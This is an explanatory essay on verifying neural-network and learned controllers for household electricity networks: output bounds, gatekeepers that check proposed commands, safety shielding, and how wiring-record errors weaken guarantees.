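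Offline verification uses software to calculate bounds on a neural network's output for every input in a given range, including untested ones. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) applies this to systems with 57 to 793 nodes. Adding the calculated worst case to the training penalty reduced the largest possible violation of generator voltage limits to at most 0.1 p.u., and to zero on a 118-node system. Without this addition, some of the bounds were too loose to use. A violation of 0.1 p.u. would be 23 volts in a British home, so even a verified bound can be too weak for a household network.

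Each of GradMAP's neural networks has only 16 hidden neurons, so bounding one would be easy, but the voltage depends on all 1,000 together. A verifier that bounds each controller separately may have to assume that every battery discharges at full power at once. This is the same problem that arises when an operator calculates export limits, and the learned behaviour would then provide no extra capacity.

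Proofs that cover the controllers and the network together exist for much smaller cases. In *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks*, Pantazis, Boelen and Chong (2026) study fixed controllers that adjust reactive power according to voltage. They derive conditions under which the reactive power stays inside a set where every customer's voltage is acceptable, even if an attacker falsifies sensor readings and commands within stated bounds. Their example has five customers. The method for learned volt-var control in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* guarantees stability by design, but does not guarantee that voltages stay within legal limits.

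In the original ARIA thesis, a backup controller takes over when the gatekeeper cannot verify the main one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a simple version for changing the layout of a power grid. This version simulates each proposed action one step ahead and takes no action if the proposed one is unsafe.

Doing nothing can be unsafe on an unbalanced feeder. In the Belgian case, leaving phase b idle on the two-node feeder pushed the voltage on phase c below its limit. A gatekeeper that rejected only the commands for phase b could cause the same violation. A low fixed limit, like the one South Australia uses as a fallback to contain unverified software, also has to be checked for each street.

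### Whether a gatekeeper would work on household networks

Dalrymple argues that testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid controller will face, and that each patch for a known failure may create a new one. A proof covers every situation in the model, including combinations no tester thought of. GradMAP's remaining violations support this argument, because a month of tests gives no limit on how large a violation might be in another month.

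A gatekeeper could also allow more power than separate limits for each home, because it checks all the proposed actions together. On the two-node feeder, the gain over robust limits would be up to 11%, the same as with a joint limit for one aggregator. But the operator would then rely on the communication link and the network model at every step.

The objection is that the proof addresses the smaller part of the risk. Dalrymple cites nuclear standards that often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Suppose a gatekeeper meets that standard whenever the wiring records are right, but the records are completely right on only 60% of feeders, as in the earlier example with clustered errors. The guarantee then does not apply to the other 40%. Even a one-in-a-million guarantee would not cover those feeders until their records were corrected.

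Allowing for every possible wiring arrangement restores the guarantee but may remove the reason for using a learned controller. On the street with three solar homes, each home could then export at most 2.9 kW. A learned controller could still choose the best time to use that allowance, but a simple limiter in each home would keep the street just as safe.

Dalrymple accepts that the guarantee holds only while the real system matches the model, and proposes continuous monitoring to check that it does. British smart meter readings are too incomplete and too slow for this. Monitoring also may not reveal a wrong record until after a command has caused a violation.

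A gatekeeper could reduce that risk by testing the records with small commands. If one battery on the three-home street exports 2.5 kW, the voltage at a neighbour on the same phase rises by 2.2 volts. The voltage at a neighbour on another phase falls by about 0.5 volts if the phases are coupled only through the neutral. A fixed error in the neighbour's meter does not affect the measured change. Exporting 2.5 kW is safe whichever phases the homes are on. The gatekeeper could raise the limits once repeated tests had ruled out the dangerous arrangements.

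Other appliances switching on and off would obscure a 2-volt change, so the tests would need many repetitions or faster readings. They would also need a working meter at each home, and would have to be run again whenever an engineer moved a connection.
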